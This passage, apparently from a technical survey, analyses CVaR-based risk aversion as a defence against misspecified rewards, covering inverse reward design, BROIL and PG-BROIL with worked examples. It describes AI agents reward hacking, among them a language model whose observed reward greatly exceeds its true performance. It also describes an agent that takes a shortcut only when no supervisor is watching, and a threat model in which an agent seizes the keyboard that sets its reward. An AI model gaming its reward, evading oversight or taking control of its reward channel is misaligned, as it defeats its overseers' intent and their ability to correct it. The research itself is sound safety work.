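| Mean, proxy only | 105 | 100 | Intended |
| CVaR over chance, proxy only | 60 | 100 | Exploit |
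| Mean, both hypotheses | 105 | 70 | Intended |
| CVaR over chance, under the mean reward | 60 | 70 | Exploit |
| CVaR across hypotheses | 105 | −50 | Intended |

The fourth row shows that having the right hypothesis in the posterior isn't enough. As with Contested in the first section, averaging the reward functions before applying CVaR removes the disagreement between them. The exploit is then valued at a certain 70, so the agent still picks it. Epistemic CVaR values it at −50.

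In this example, an agent that averages over both hypotheses also makes the right choice. Epistemic caution makes a difference if the exploit's proxy return is higher, say 150. The exploit's mean across the hypotheses is then 110, which beats 105, so the averaging agent picks it. Epistemic CVaR still gives it −50. The averaging agent rejects this exploit only if the second hypothesis has a probability above 22.5%, while epistemic CVaR at α = 0.1 rejects it above 2.25%. The threshold is ten times lower because CVaR multiplies the weight of the second hypothesis by 1/α, the same factor that magnifies errors when CVaR applies to chance.

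### Robustness to wrong probabilities

The result of Chow and colleagues about an adversary who distorts the transition probabilities shows that CVaR protects against some errors in those probabilities, but this protection doesn't extend to a wrong reward. The adversary can change only how often things happen, while the reward for each state and action stays fixed. In the example, the exploit has one possible proxy return, 100, so the adversary has no probability to move. The agent's model doesn't include the true return of −50, even as an unlikely outcome.

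Leike and colleagues separate *robustness problems*, in which the reward is right but something else makes the task hard, from *specification problems*, in which the reward is wrong. In one of their robustness problems, an agent must cross a lava lake by a bridge that has moved one cell since training. They suggest risk-sensitive policies for this problem, because an agent that keeps away from the lava is safer and also earns more reward. In a specification problem, they note, the faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct it.

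### Exploits that happen to be risky

Aversion to chance can prevent an exploit when the exploit's proxy return is volatile. Suppose a software glitch gives a proxy return of 400 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 120, so an ordinary agent prefers it to the intended policy. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0, so a cautious agent does not. But the cautious agent would also reject a legitimate policy with the same spread, and it would choose the glitch if it found a way to make the glitch fail less than 8.5% of the time.

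Designers could make exploits risky on purpose. In another environment from Leike and colleagues, a shortcut costs the agent 30 points if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, so it can avoid the risk by taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. Leike and colleagues suggest randomised inspections as one remedy.

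Inspections the agent can't foresee would deter a cautious agent more than an ordinary one. Suppose an exploit has a proxy return of 150, and an inspector catches it in 5% of episodes and deducts 200. The exploit's mean return is then 140, so an ordinary agent still prefers it to the intended policy, whose mean is 105. The exploit's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50, so a cautious agent prefers the intended policy, whose CVaR is 60. This works only if the inspector can recognise the exploit, which means the proxy now contains some of the information it lacked.

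### The reward as a hidden variable

A third objection is that an agent can treat its ignorance as if it were chance. This is correct, and the argument depends on the agent not doing so. Rigter and colleagues do this for unknown dynamics. Their planner treats the transition function as a hidden variable with a prior distribution and applies CVaR to the return in the enlarged problem. They assume that the reward function is known, but the same construction works for an unknown reward.

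If a reward hypothesis θ is drawn from the posterior at the start of each episode and hidden from the agent, the episode's return is the total reward under θ. In the running example, where the exploit's proxy return is 100, the exploit now returns −50 with probability 0.2 and 100 otherwise. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −50, compared with 60 for the intended policy, so the agent picks the intended policy. This is the joint risk measure from the first section, which applies the same CVaR formula to a distribution of returns that includes the doubt about the reward.

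The details of the construction matter:

- **The draw must last for the whole episode.** Suppose the exploit takes 1,000 steps and earns 0.1 per step under the proxy and −0.05 under the second hypothesis. If the model drew a new hypothesis at every step, the errors would mostly cancel out. The total would have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of about 1.9, which gives a CVaR of about 67, and the agent would pick the exploit again.
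- **The planner needs more memory.** The method that carries a running threshold subtracts each reward as it arrives. When the true reward is hidden, the planner must instead keep a separate running total for each hypothesis.

Aversion to chance therefore gives no protection against a wrong reward when the agent's model has a single reward function, whether that is a hand-written proxy or a posterior mean. This conclusion doesn't apply to every use of CVaR on returns.

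### When every hypothesis is wrong

Epistemic methods also fail when the posterior gives zero probability to every hypothesis in which the exploit is bad. In the example with the more tempting exploit, a hypothesis with a probability of 2.25% was enough to change the decision at α = 0.1. If its probability had been zero, no α would have been small enough, because CVaR can only multiply the probabilities in the posterior. If every hypothesis scores the exploit at 150, the agent is certain that the exploit is good and picks it.

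*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) shows the same dependence for an agent that judges its actions by the worst of several plausible world-models. In one world-model, the agent's reward is whatever number appears at a certain keyboard, so the best plan is to take over the keyboard. In a more benign one, the takeover earns little because it wouldn't satisfy the human operators. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from trying a takeover to find out which model is right. The pessimistic agent avoids the takeover, but only if it is pessimistic enough that the models it considers include both of these.

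Some other defences have a similar requirement. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (Ishikawa and Tamano, 2026) studies rules for choosing medical treatments when the measured benefit may be overstated. Its method subtracts an upper bound on the possible overstatement before comparing rules. The guarantee holds only if the bound is valid, and the subtraction changes the ranking only if it affects some rules more than others. In the original example, deducting 150 from both policies would give the cautious agent −90 for the intended policy and −50 for the exploit, so it would still pick the exploit.

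Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of rewards where value estimates or human annotators disagree. The method assumes that reward errors are small wherever disagreement is small. This assumption fails when all the estimates and annotators make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are also a danger when developers train language models against several reward models.

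An agent may fail even if its model class includes the right answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that Bayesian agents that try to correct for corrupt rewards can still suffer nearly the largest possible loss, even under helpful assumptions: only a limited number of states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. One remedy they propose is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from outside that state. For example, a person could tell the robot while it is in the kitchen that standing in the shower is worthless, and the broken sensor would not affect that message.

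### What experiments have tested

There seems to be no published experiment that trains a CVaR agent and an ordinary agent on the same misspecified reward and compares their true returns. Leike and colleagues tested A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to step back and forth in the boat race and to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. Rainbow, like C51, learns a distribution of returns but chooses actions by the mean, so its failure doesn't show how a risk-averse agent would behave.

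*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted these environments for language models, again without risk-averse agents. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two cells. In the tomato task, its observed reward averaged 13.26, compared with 3.41 for the tomatoes it actually watered. Training smaller models directly on the observed reward widened the gap between observed and true performance.

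Two other experiments do include CVaR. Ni and Lai compared three learning methods that treat reversed comparisons differently on a small synthetic problem, but all three used the same planner, which maximised CVaR at α = 0.2. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) compared CVaR over trajectories with CVaR across reward hypotheses on TrashBot, a simulated litter-collecting robot. However, the two methods also differed in their training data and how they learned.

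The invariance argument is mathematical and doesn't need an experiment. How often caution makes things worse is an empirical question, because it depends on whether real exploits tend to have steadier proxy returns than the behaviour designers want. A first test could use the tomato task, penalising the agent for using the bucket and comparing how large the penalty must be before cautious and ordinary agents stop using it.

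## CVaR across reward hypotheses in inverse reward design and BROIL

An agent with epistemic risk aversion needs a posterior over reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives one from the proxy reward by considering which other reward functions the designer could have intended.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot whose designer, Alice, wants it to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt and writes a reward function that works well there. After deployment, the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. The reward it computes for lava is an accident of how she wrote the function, and a robot that takes this reward literally may drive into the lava.

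### The stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to choose a proxy reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. The choice is therefore weak evidence about anything absent from that environment.

In their model, a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Write w̃ for the proxy's weights, w for a candidate set of true weights, and φ̃ for the average features of an agent that follows the proxy in the training environment. The probability that a designer who wants w chooses w̃ is

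P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β wᵀφ̃)

where a larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the total of the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have chosen. Dividing by it stops a hypothesis from looking well supported only because it gives every trajectory a high reward.

For example, suppose the training map has a dirt road and a grass road, the designer can choose between two proxies, one leading to each road, and β is 1. Under hypothesis D, the dirt road is worth 2 and the grass road 0, and under hypothesis G the values are reversed. A designer who means D picks the dirt proxy with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and one who means G picks it with probability 0.12. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at first, seeing the dirt proxy raises the probability of D to 88%.

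We can split D into two versions, one where lava carries a penalty of 100 and one where it carries none. On a map without lava, no proxy can lead the robot into lava, so both versions have the same likelihood. The agent therefore stays as unsure about lava as it was under its prior, even if Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of exactly zero.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first sums over a random sample of proxies. The second uses the corresponding term from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a demonstrator picks each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. This second approximation amounts to running the proxy in the training environment and treating the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations.

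### Planning for the worst sample

Planning with the posterior mean would hide the disagreement about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw samples w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and look for the trajectory ξ with the best worst case:

max over ξ of min over i of wᵢᵀφ(ξ)

With N equally likely samples, the minimum equals CVaR across hypotheses at any α up to 1/N. The minimum tends to fall as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme hypothesis, whereas CVaR at a fixed α converges.

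"Inverse Reward Design" also tries a stricter rule that takes the minimum reward across samples separately at each step. Suppose mud has a reward of -10 and sand 0 in one sample, and the reverse holds in another. A path over one cell of each has a total reward of -10 under both samples. The per-step rule gives it -20 because it treats both terrains as bad, which is true in neither sample.

In a preliminary comparison, the per-step rule was nonetheless much more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that it makes up for imperfect sampling. It needs only one sample in which lava is bad, while the whole-trajectory rule needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every terrain at once. (Some methods for language models similarly take the worst case response by response.)

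Worst-case planning also depends on where the rewards' zero point is set. Adding the same features to every option can change which option has the best worst case, although it never changes which has the highest mean. Suppose an agent must go left or right, and the designer shifts the features of both options so that those for going right are all zero. Going right then works like a default behaviour, because it is worth 0 under every hypothesis and the agent goes left only if that has a positive value under all of them.

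Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three ways to set the zero point of each reward hypothesis. If the initial state is worth zero, a robot unsure of the reward tends to stay where it is. If the average features from training are worth zero, it tends to do what it would have done in training. The third method compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same hypothesis. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps usually had a route similar to those in training.

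### The lava gridworld

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on Lavaland, a grid whose cells are target, grass, dirt or lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper measured how often the robot entered a lava cell, and compared robots that used inverse reward design with one that followed the proxy reward literally.

In two simple versions, the robot had features that identified the terrain. The first tested for side effects by adding lava only after training. The second tested for reward hacking, using two sensors that agreed on every training cell. On the test map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its reward function literally could rely on the wrong sensor and head for the lava. Inverse reward design treats reward functions that rely on either sensor as equally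 likely, so the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

In two harder versions, the robot had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on its terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In the raw-observation version, the designer fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier version, they trained a classifier to recognise those terrains and assigned the rewards to its labels.

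Inverse reward design reduced side effects and reward hacking in the simple versions, and the results with raw observations were similar. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had to give each lava cell one of the three familiar labels, and there was a good chance that it would label at least one lava cell a target. The posterior also included only reward functions that were linear in the raw observations, even though the behaviour it was fitted to depended on the classifier's labels.

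The experiment supports the central idea that an agent can infer which parts of its reward function to distrust. It is weaker evidence that the resulting behaviour is useful, because the measure counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also picked their planning rule in the preliminary comparison, which used the features from the two simple versions.

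*Inverse Reward Design* notes that risk aversion can make a robot too cautious, so that it avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. The paper predicts that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to using the posterior well, an approach that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up. Inference also requires solving planning problems, which becomes slow in complex environments. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no linear reward function would come close to the true one. The model also assumes that designers make independent errors, but real designers may be systematically biased.

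The Lavaland experiment involved no human designers, but participants in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) wrote reward functions for gridworlds, either for one map at a time or for all the maps together.

### Weighing the tail against the mean

Brown and colleagues argue that planning for the worst reward function is often too cautious. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner risks much less harm when it meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. Even a car is too cautious if it never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), lets the user choose how much weight to give the tail.

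BROIL starts from N reward hypotheses R₁, …, R_N with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. The hypotheses can come from a prior, demonstrations or inverse reward design. If they are samples from a posterior, each has probability 1/N.

For each policy, let u(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. A visit after t steps counts as γᵗ, so the visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 20 at γ = 0.95. The policy's expected return under hypothesis i is then

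ρᵢ = Σ over s, a of u(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a)

This is linear in u. If a policy visits a cell twice as often, the cell contributes twice as much to the expected return, whatever its reward. BROIL looks for the policy that maximises

λ E[ρ] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α(ρ)

where both terms are taken across the hypotheses. At λ = 1 the agent maximises the mean and ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the tail.

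Each ρᵢ is already an average over random transitions and the policy's random choices, so CVaR is applied to N averages and does not measure aleatoric risk. In the example from the first section, BROIL therefore picks Gamble for any λ and α below 1.

### The linear programme

Brown and colleagues combine this objective with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. In the notation used here, the problem is to choose u, a threshold σ and shortfalls z₁, …, z_N that

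maximise λ Σᵢ pᵢρᵢ + (1 − λ) (σ − (1/α) Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ)

subject to

1. zᵢ ≥ σ − ρᵢ for every hypothesis i
2. zᵢ ≥ 0 for every hypothesis i
3. Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ over s′, a′ of P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) for every state s
4. u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a

The first term of the objective is the mean across hypotheses, and the second is CVaR. Lines 1 and 2 make zᵢ at least the amount by which ρᵢ falls short of σ, or zero if it doesn't fall short. Since the objective penalises each zᵢ, the solver sets it to exactly that amount. This replaces the nonlinear term (σ − ρᵢ)₊ in the CVaR formula.

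Line 3 makes the visits physically possible. The visits to a state must equal the probability p₀(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Without this line, the solver could put all the visits on the most rewarding cell, even if the agent had no way to reach it. Line 4 rules out negative visits. The policy then follows from the solution by division:

π(a | s) = u(s, a) / Σ over a′ of u(s, a′)

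Every expression is linear, so a standard solver can find the best policy in polynomial time. On a grid of 3,600 states, the solver took about two minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues contrast this with the two hours that Chow and colleagues' planner needed for CVaR over chance on a grid of similar size. The comparison is loose because the planners solve different problems and the two minutes don't include the time to obtain the posterior.

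One reason the epistemic problem is easier is that it doesn't require memory of past rewards, which CVaR over chance can. CVaR across hypotheses depends only on expected visits, and a memoryless policy can produce any expected visits that a policy with memory can. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove this for an agent that picks one of several policies at random at the start and then sticks to it, by showing that a single memoryless policy that chooses randomly in each state has the same expected visits. The argument assumes that the agent learns nothing new about the reward during the episode. If it did, remembering what it had learned could help.

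The starting distribution p₀ matters more than in ordinary planning, where one policy can be best from every starting state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with uncertain rewards in which the policy with the best worst case depends on where the agent starts.

### Flipping a coin as a hedge

The division in the last step can give a stochastic policy, and sometimes every optimal policy is stochastic. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Action A has a return of 10 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, and action B has the reverse. At any α up to 0.5, each action has a CVaR of 0 across the hypotheses. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected return of 5 under both hypotheses, so its CVaR is 5. The mean across hypotheses is 5 for A, B and the coin flip, so the coin flip has the highest BROIL objective of the three for any λ below 1.

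The amount of mixing can also depend on λ. If A yielded 12 instead of 10, BROIL would choose A about 45% of the time for λ below 0.91 and always for λ above 0.91.

The coin doesn't improve the worst chance outcome, because the agent still gets either 10 or 0 in any one episode. Under the joint distribution over chance and hypotheses, each result has probability one half with or without the coin, so joint CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0 in both cases. In BROIL, the adversary from the first section can change only the probabilities of the hypotheses. In joint CVaR, it can also change those of the coin, so it can make the agent lose the flip.

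Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, prove a general version of this contrast. A random mixture of options never has a higher CVaR than the best single option when the probabilities are known, but it can be strictly better when they are ambiguous and the decision maker plans for the worst case. In their example, a player names a colour and draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls, losing a dollar if the colours match and winning a dollar if they don't. Every ball might be the colour the player names, so the worst expected result is a loss of one dollar. If the player instead picks the colour by flipping a fair coin, the expected result is zero whatever the urn contains.

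BROIL's objective also doesn't depend on how often the agent flips the coin. Suppose the agent faces the choice between A and B a hundred times. If it flips each time, its total will probably be between about 400 and 600 under either hypothesis. If it flips once and repeats the same action, its total will be 1,000 or 0. Both methods have an expected total of 500 under each hypothesis, so BROIL values them equally. A designer who is risk-averse about the actual total should prefer a new flip each time.

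The hedge also requires the agent to commit to following the coin flip. Once the coin lands on A, the agent is about to take an action whose CVaR is 0, and if it recalculated then, it would want to flip again. Delage and colleagues explain that a decision maker who benefits from randomising commits to the random rule before seeing its result.

### Absolute return and baseline regret

The version of BROIL described so far applies CVaR to the expected return itself. A second version applies it to the policy's margin over a demonstrator, which Brown and colleagues call baseline regret:

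ρ(π, Rᵢ) − ρ(π_E, Rᵢ)

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The algorithm estimates its return under each hypothesis from the features in the demonstrations. The margin replaces ρᵢ in line 1 of the linear programme, and the rest stays the same. The mean changes by the same amount for every policy, so both versions have the same optimal policies at λ = 1.

They can disagree at lower values of λ because they put different hypotheses in the tail. Suppose an agent can reach an exit by a detour over six white cells or by a shortcut over two white cells and one red cell. The demonstrator took the detour. Under one hypothesis, white cells cost 5 and red cells 6. Under the other, white cells cost 1 and red cells 10. Without discounting, the two routes compare as follows:

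| Measure | White 5, red 6 | White 1, red 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the detour | −30 | −6 | −30 |
| Return of the shortcut | −16 | −12 | −16 |
| Detour minus demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut minus demonstrator | 14 | −6 | −6 |

At λ = 0 and a small α, the absolute version takes the shortcut because its worst hypothesis is that every cell carries a large penalty. The regret version takes the detour. If every cell carries a large penalty, the demonstrator did badly too, so the penalties cancel out in the comparison. The worst hypothesis is then that red is much worse than white and the demonstrator knew it. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the regret version switches to the shortcut once λ exceeds 0.6.

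Baseline regret solves the zero-point problem from inverse reward design by making the demonstrator's behaviour worth zero under every hypothesis. An unsure agent then tends to copy the demonstrator, which is sensible if the demonstrator is competent but gives the agent less reason to improve on a bad one. Baseline regret also cannot be used without demonstrations.

### Machine replacement

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a maintenance problem without demonstrations, so they used the absolute version. A machine ages through four states, and in each one the agent can replace worn parts or do nothing. Replacement has an uncertain, normally distributed cost. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a long tail of very high costs, and this tail grows as the machine ages. The discount factor is 0.95, and the machine is equally likely to start in any state.

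The experiment used 2,000 reward functions drawn from the prior, with α set to 0.01, so the tail was the worst 20. At λ = 1 the agent never replaced parts, because doing nothing had a higher expected return. At λ = 0 it sometimes replaced them in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. At values in between, it sometimes replaced parts, and did so more often as λ fell. Accepting a slightly lower expected return greatly improved CVaR.

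The random replacements hedge in the same way as the coin flip. A hypothesis that makes ageing very expensive need not make parts expensive too, so dividing the visits between the two actions limits the damage whether ageing or parts turn out to be expensive. The hedge is also useful in practice for a factory with many machines, because about the planned share of them will get new parts. The owner of a single machine would still bear the full cost of whichever action the agent happened to pick.

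### An ambiguous demonstration

The other experiment used a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs and an exit in the bottom right corner. Moves were deterministic, so all the risk came from uncertainty about the reward. One demonstration showed a path to the exit that used only white cells. This suggested that white was better than red but didn't show by how much. It also didn't show what to do from the top right, where the shortest path to the exit crossed red cells.

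Brown and colleagues used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to draw 2,000 reward functions from the posterior. The method's likelihood assumes that the demonstrator usually takes the best action and that worse mistakes are less likely. They set α to 0.05, so the tail was the worst 100 samples.

"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" compares BROIL with two other methods. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning ignores risk and looks for a policy that matches the demonstrator's features on average and is otherwise as random as possible. LPAL, which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2008, maximises the policy's margin over the demonstrator under the worst reward function in a fixed set. It has no posterior, so an implausible reward function counts as much as a likely one.

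The methods behaved quite differently:

| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| BROIL, λ = 1 | Took the shortcut through red |
| BROIL, baseline regret, λ = 0 | Avoided red completely |
| BROIL, absolute return, λ = 0 | Took a shortcut through one red cell at the far right |
| Maximum-entropy method | Moved very randomly, sometimes through red and sometimes away from the exit |
| LPAL | Avoided red, but moved randomly and didn't always finish quickly |

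As λ rose, the regret version became more willing to cross red. The absolute version took its shortcut because its tail included hypotheses in which white cells had large penalties and red cells only slightly larger ones. In one state, it also chose a different action from the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues attribute this to their allowance for mistakes, since the policy matched all of the demonstrator's actions when they assumed a more reliable demonstrator.

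"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" reports that both versions of BROIL clearly outperformed the other methods. However, the evaluation scored every policy across the posterior samples rather than against a chosen true reward function. At λ = 0, BROIL maximises CVaR over those same samples, so no other policy could have a higher score on that measure. The experiment therefore confirms that the linear programme works, but doesn't show which policy the demonstrator would have preferred.

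LPAL was also at a disadvantage because Brown and colleagues dropped one of its assumptions. The original version assumes that the features' true weights can't be negative, so which features are good is given in advance. In Brown and colleagues' setting, the agent has to infer this. Syed and colleagues had suggested a similar change for agents that don't know which features are good. Without the assumption, the worst reward function can penalise any difference from the demonstrator's features, even an improvement. LPAL can then do no better than match them, which explains its slow and random routes.

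Even the original LPAL has trouble with poor demonstrators. In a driving simulation by Syed and colleagues, one expert drove fast but collided with other cars and often left the road. Averaged over randomly chosen true rewards, that expert scored 8.25, LPAL scored 8.84, and an older, slower algorithm scored 9.83. Syed and colleagues suggest that LPAL doesn't choose well among several policies that beat the expert.

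*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar change of route with a different risk measure. The agent knows the reward of every tile except one, whose reward has a prior with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When the agent plans with the posterior mean after a demonstration, it crosses the unknown tile, because going up through it has a value of 8.0 and going left has a value of 5.2. When the agent maximises the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of going up falls to 2.7, and the agent goes around the tile. For a normal distribution, this rule is equivalent to maximising CVaR at an α of about 0.06.

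### What BROIL needs from its posterior

Brown and colleagues stress that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety. It protects against the uncertainty in the agent's posterior, so its policies may not match what people would consider safe. The user chooses λ and α, and a poor choice of trade-off will produce a poor policy.

Obtaining the posterior can also be harder than solving the linear programme. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning typically solves a planning problem for every reward function it considers, which is feasible on a small grid but difficult in complex control tasks. The linear programme needs a variable for every state-action pair, so it can't directly handle continuous positions and speeds. Brown and colleagues proposed policy gradients as one way around this limitation, and Javed and colleagues developed the approach a year later.

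## PG-BROIL and reward risk in learned control policies

Javed and colleagues kept BROIL's objective, a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR across reward hypotheses, but replaced the linear programme with a policy gradient. Their method, PG-BROIL, learns by trial and error, so it doesn't require the transition probabilities, and it can train neural-network policies.

### One batch of episodes, many reward functions

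For a given policy, the reward function doesn't affect what happens in an episode, only how good the episode was. PG-BROIL can therefore score the same episodes under every hypothesis. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Score every episode under each of the N hypotheses. The average score under hypothesis i is an estimate of the policy's expected return vᵢ.
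3. Find the threshold σ that maximises σ − (1/α) Σᵢ pᵢ(σ − vᵢ)₊, the formula for CVaR from the first section.
4. Adjust the policy, with extra weight on the hypotheses for which vᵢ is at or below σ.

The third step is quick because the formula's graph consists of straight segments that meet at v₁, …, v_N. The maximum is at one of these points, so the algorithm only has to check N values. The extra scoring takes computing time but doesn't require extra episodes. Running episodes is often what uses the most resources in reinforcement learning.

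Suppose a robot runs four episodes, and hypotheses A to D are equally likely:

| | A | B | C | D | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | −14 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| Episode 2 | −10 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 6 |
| Episode 3 | 2 | −8 | −4 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Episode 4 | −10 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 5.5 |
| Average | −8 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 3 |

At α = 0.3, the formula gives −8 for σ = −8, −6.3 for σ = 2, −9 for σ = 6 and −18 for σ = 12. The largest of these values, −6.3, is the CVaR, so the threshold is 2 and the extra weight goes to A and B.

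The policy gradient is then

(1/M) Σ over episodes Σ over t of wₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where M is the number of episodes and

wₜ = Σᵢ pᵢ Φₜⁱ (λ + ((1 − λ)/α) · 1[vᵢ ≤ σ])

Here Φₜⁱ is the advantage of the action under hypothesis i, meaning how much better it did than the policy's average from that state. The factor 1[vᵢ ≤ σ] is 1 for hypotheses at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. A positive wₜ makes the action more likely. At λ = 1, wₜ is the ordinary advantage under the posterior mean reward, and at λ = 0 only the hypotheses in the tail contribute. Because wₜ replaces the usual advantage, PG-BROIL works with standard algorithms such as PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy.

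### Bad episodes and bad hypotheses

CVaR over episodes selects a row of the table, in this case Episode 3, which is the worst under the mean reward, so its gradient makes that episode's actions less likely. PG-BROIL applies CVaR across hypotheses instead, which selects columns. The result depends mostly on A, the hypothesis under which the policy does worst on average. A fills 25 of the 30 percentage points in the tail and B the other 5, so at λ = 0 the correct weights are 0.83 for A and 0.17 for B. Episode 3 was 10 above average under A and 10 below average under B, which gives a net push of 6.7 towards its actions, the opposite direction from CVaR over episodes at the same α.

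PG-BROIL's published formula doesn't reproduce these weights, because it counts the full probability of every hypothesis at or below the threshold. It gives A and B the same weight, 0.83, so the two effects cancel out and Episode 3 doesn't affect the update. The error shrinks as the number of hypotheses grows, but some of the experiments used very few.

### Three tests with a given prior

Javed and colleagues first gave the agent a prior over rewards, so that errors in inferring a posterior couldn't affect the results.

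In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The reward at each step was the cart's position times an unknown number c, with seven equally likely values from −1 to 0.2. Positions left of centre are negative, and c averages −0.4, so driving left has the highest expected return. But driving left loses reward if c is 0.2, while staying in the centre earns zero for any c. As λ fell, the learned policies had a higher CVaR and a lower expected return.

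The return under each hypothesis is c times the sum of the cart's positions. Each hypothesis has probability 1/7, which is larger than the tail fraction of 0.05, so CVaR is the return under the worst hypothesis. An ideal agent would stay near the centre on average for λ below 1/3 and go as far left as it could for λ above 1/3. The published formula gives the worst hypothesis a weight of 20/7 instead of 1, which moves the switch to about λ = 0.59. So λ may not accurately describe the intended trade-off in this test.

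In Pointmass, a robot moves across a plane towards a goal, with small random disturbances. Grey regions on the way have an uncertain effect c:

| c | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The average of c is +5, and Javed and colleagues write that crossing is favourable on average but could be highly unfavourable. However, their reward formula subtracts c, which, taken literally, would give crossing an average reward of −5, with a worst case of −50 and a best case of +500. The description is correct only if c is added, and the appendix doesn't resolve the conflict. The copy held by the US National Science Foundation has the same formula.

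The learned behaviour fits the description better than it fits the formula, so the minus sign in the formula is probably a misprint. At high λ the robot drove straight through the grey region, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and at low λ it took a longer path almost entirely outside it.

At λ = 0, training was unstable. The resulting policy had a lower mean and CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2, even though CVaR was its only objective. Javed and colleagues suspect that the sharp cut-off at the CVaR threshold caused the instability, since a small change in the estimated returns can move a hypothesis into or out of the tail. They also tried entropic risk, which weights each hypothesis in proportion to pᵢ exp(−b vᵢ) and has no cut-off. The results were similar, although at λ = 0 and 0.2 the robot crossed the edge of the grey region instead of avoiding it entirely.

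The third test, Reacher, used a simulated arm with two joints. A red area near the goal gave a bonus of 2 with probability 0.8, a penalty of 2 with probability 0.1, and no change otherwise. The area added 1.4 to the reward on average, and the arm entered it in fewer episodes as λ fell.

### A posterior from ranked demonstrations

The remaining tests needed a posterior over reward functions, and standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is too slow for most control tasks. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) offers a faster method, Bayesian REX, which learns from rankings of demonstrations. A reward hypothesis becomes more probable if it gives higher scores to the demonstrations that people preferred. Checking a hypothesis only requires scoring the ranked demonstrations, so the method could draw 200,000 samples for Atari games. Policies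 trained on the inferred rewards beat T-REX, which uses a single best-fitting reward function, in three of five games.

In Javed and colleagues' experiments, the method labelled Bayesian REX trains a policy on the posterior mean reward. This makes it a good control for PG-BROIL, which uses the same kind of posterior but adds CVaR.

They also compared PG-BROIL with RAIL, which builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. The agent incurs a higher cost when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the agent's, so it learns to resemble the expert. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, found that GAIL agents had more very high-cost episodes than the experts they imitated on several simulated robots. They added a CVaR penalty on the worst 10% of episodes, as scored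 by the discriminator, and reported a smaller tail risk than GAIL's. RAIL is therefore averse to aleatoric risk under one learned cost function at a time.

### TrashBot

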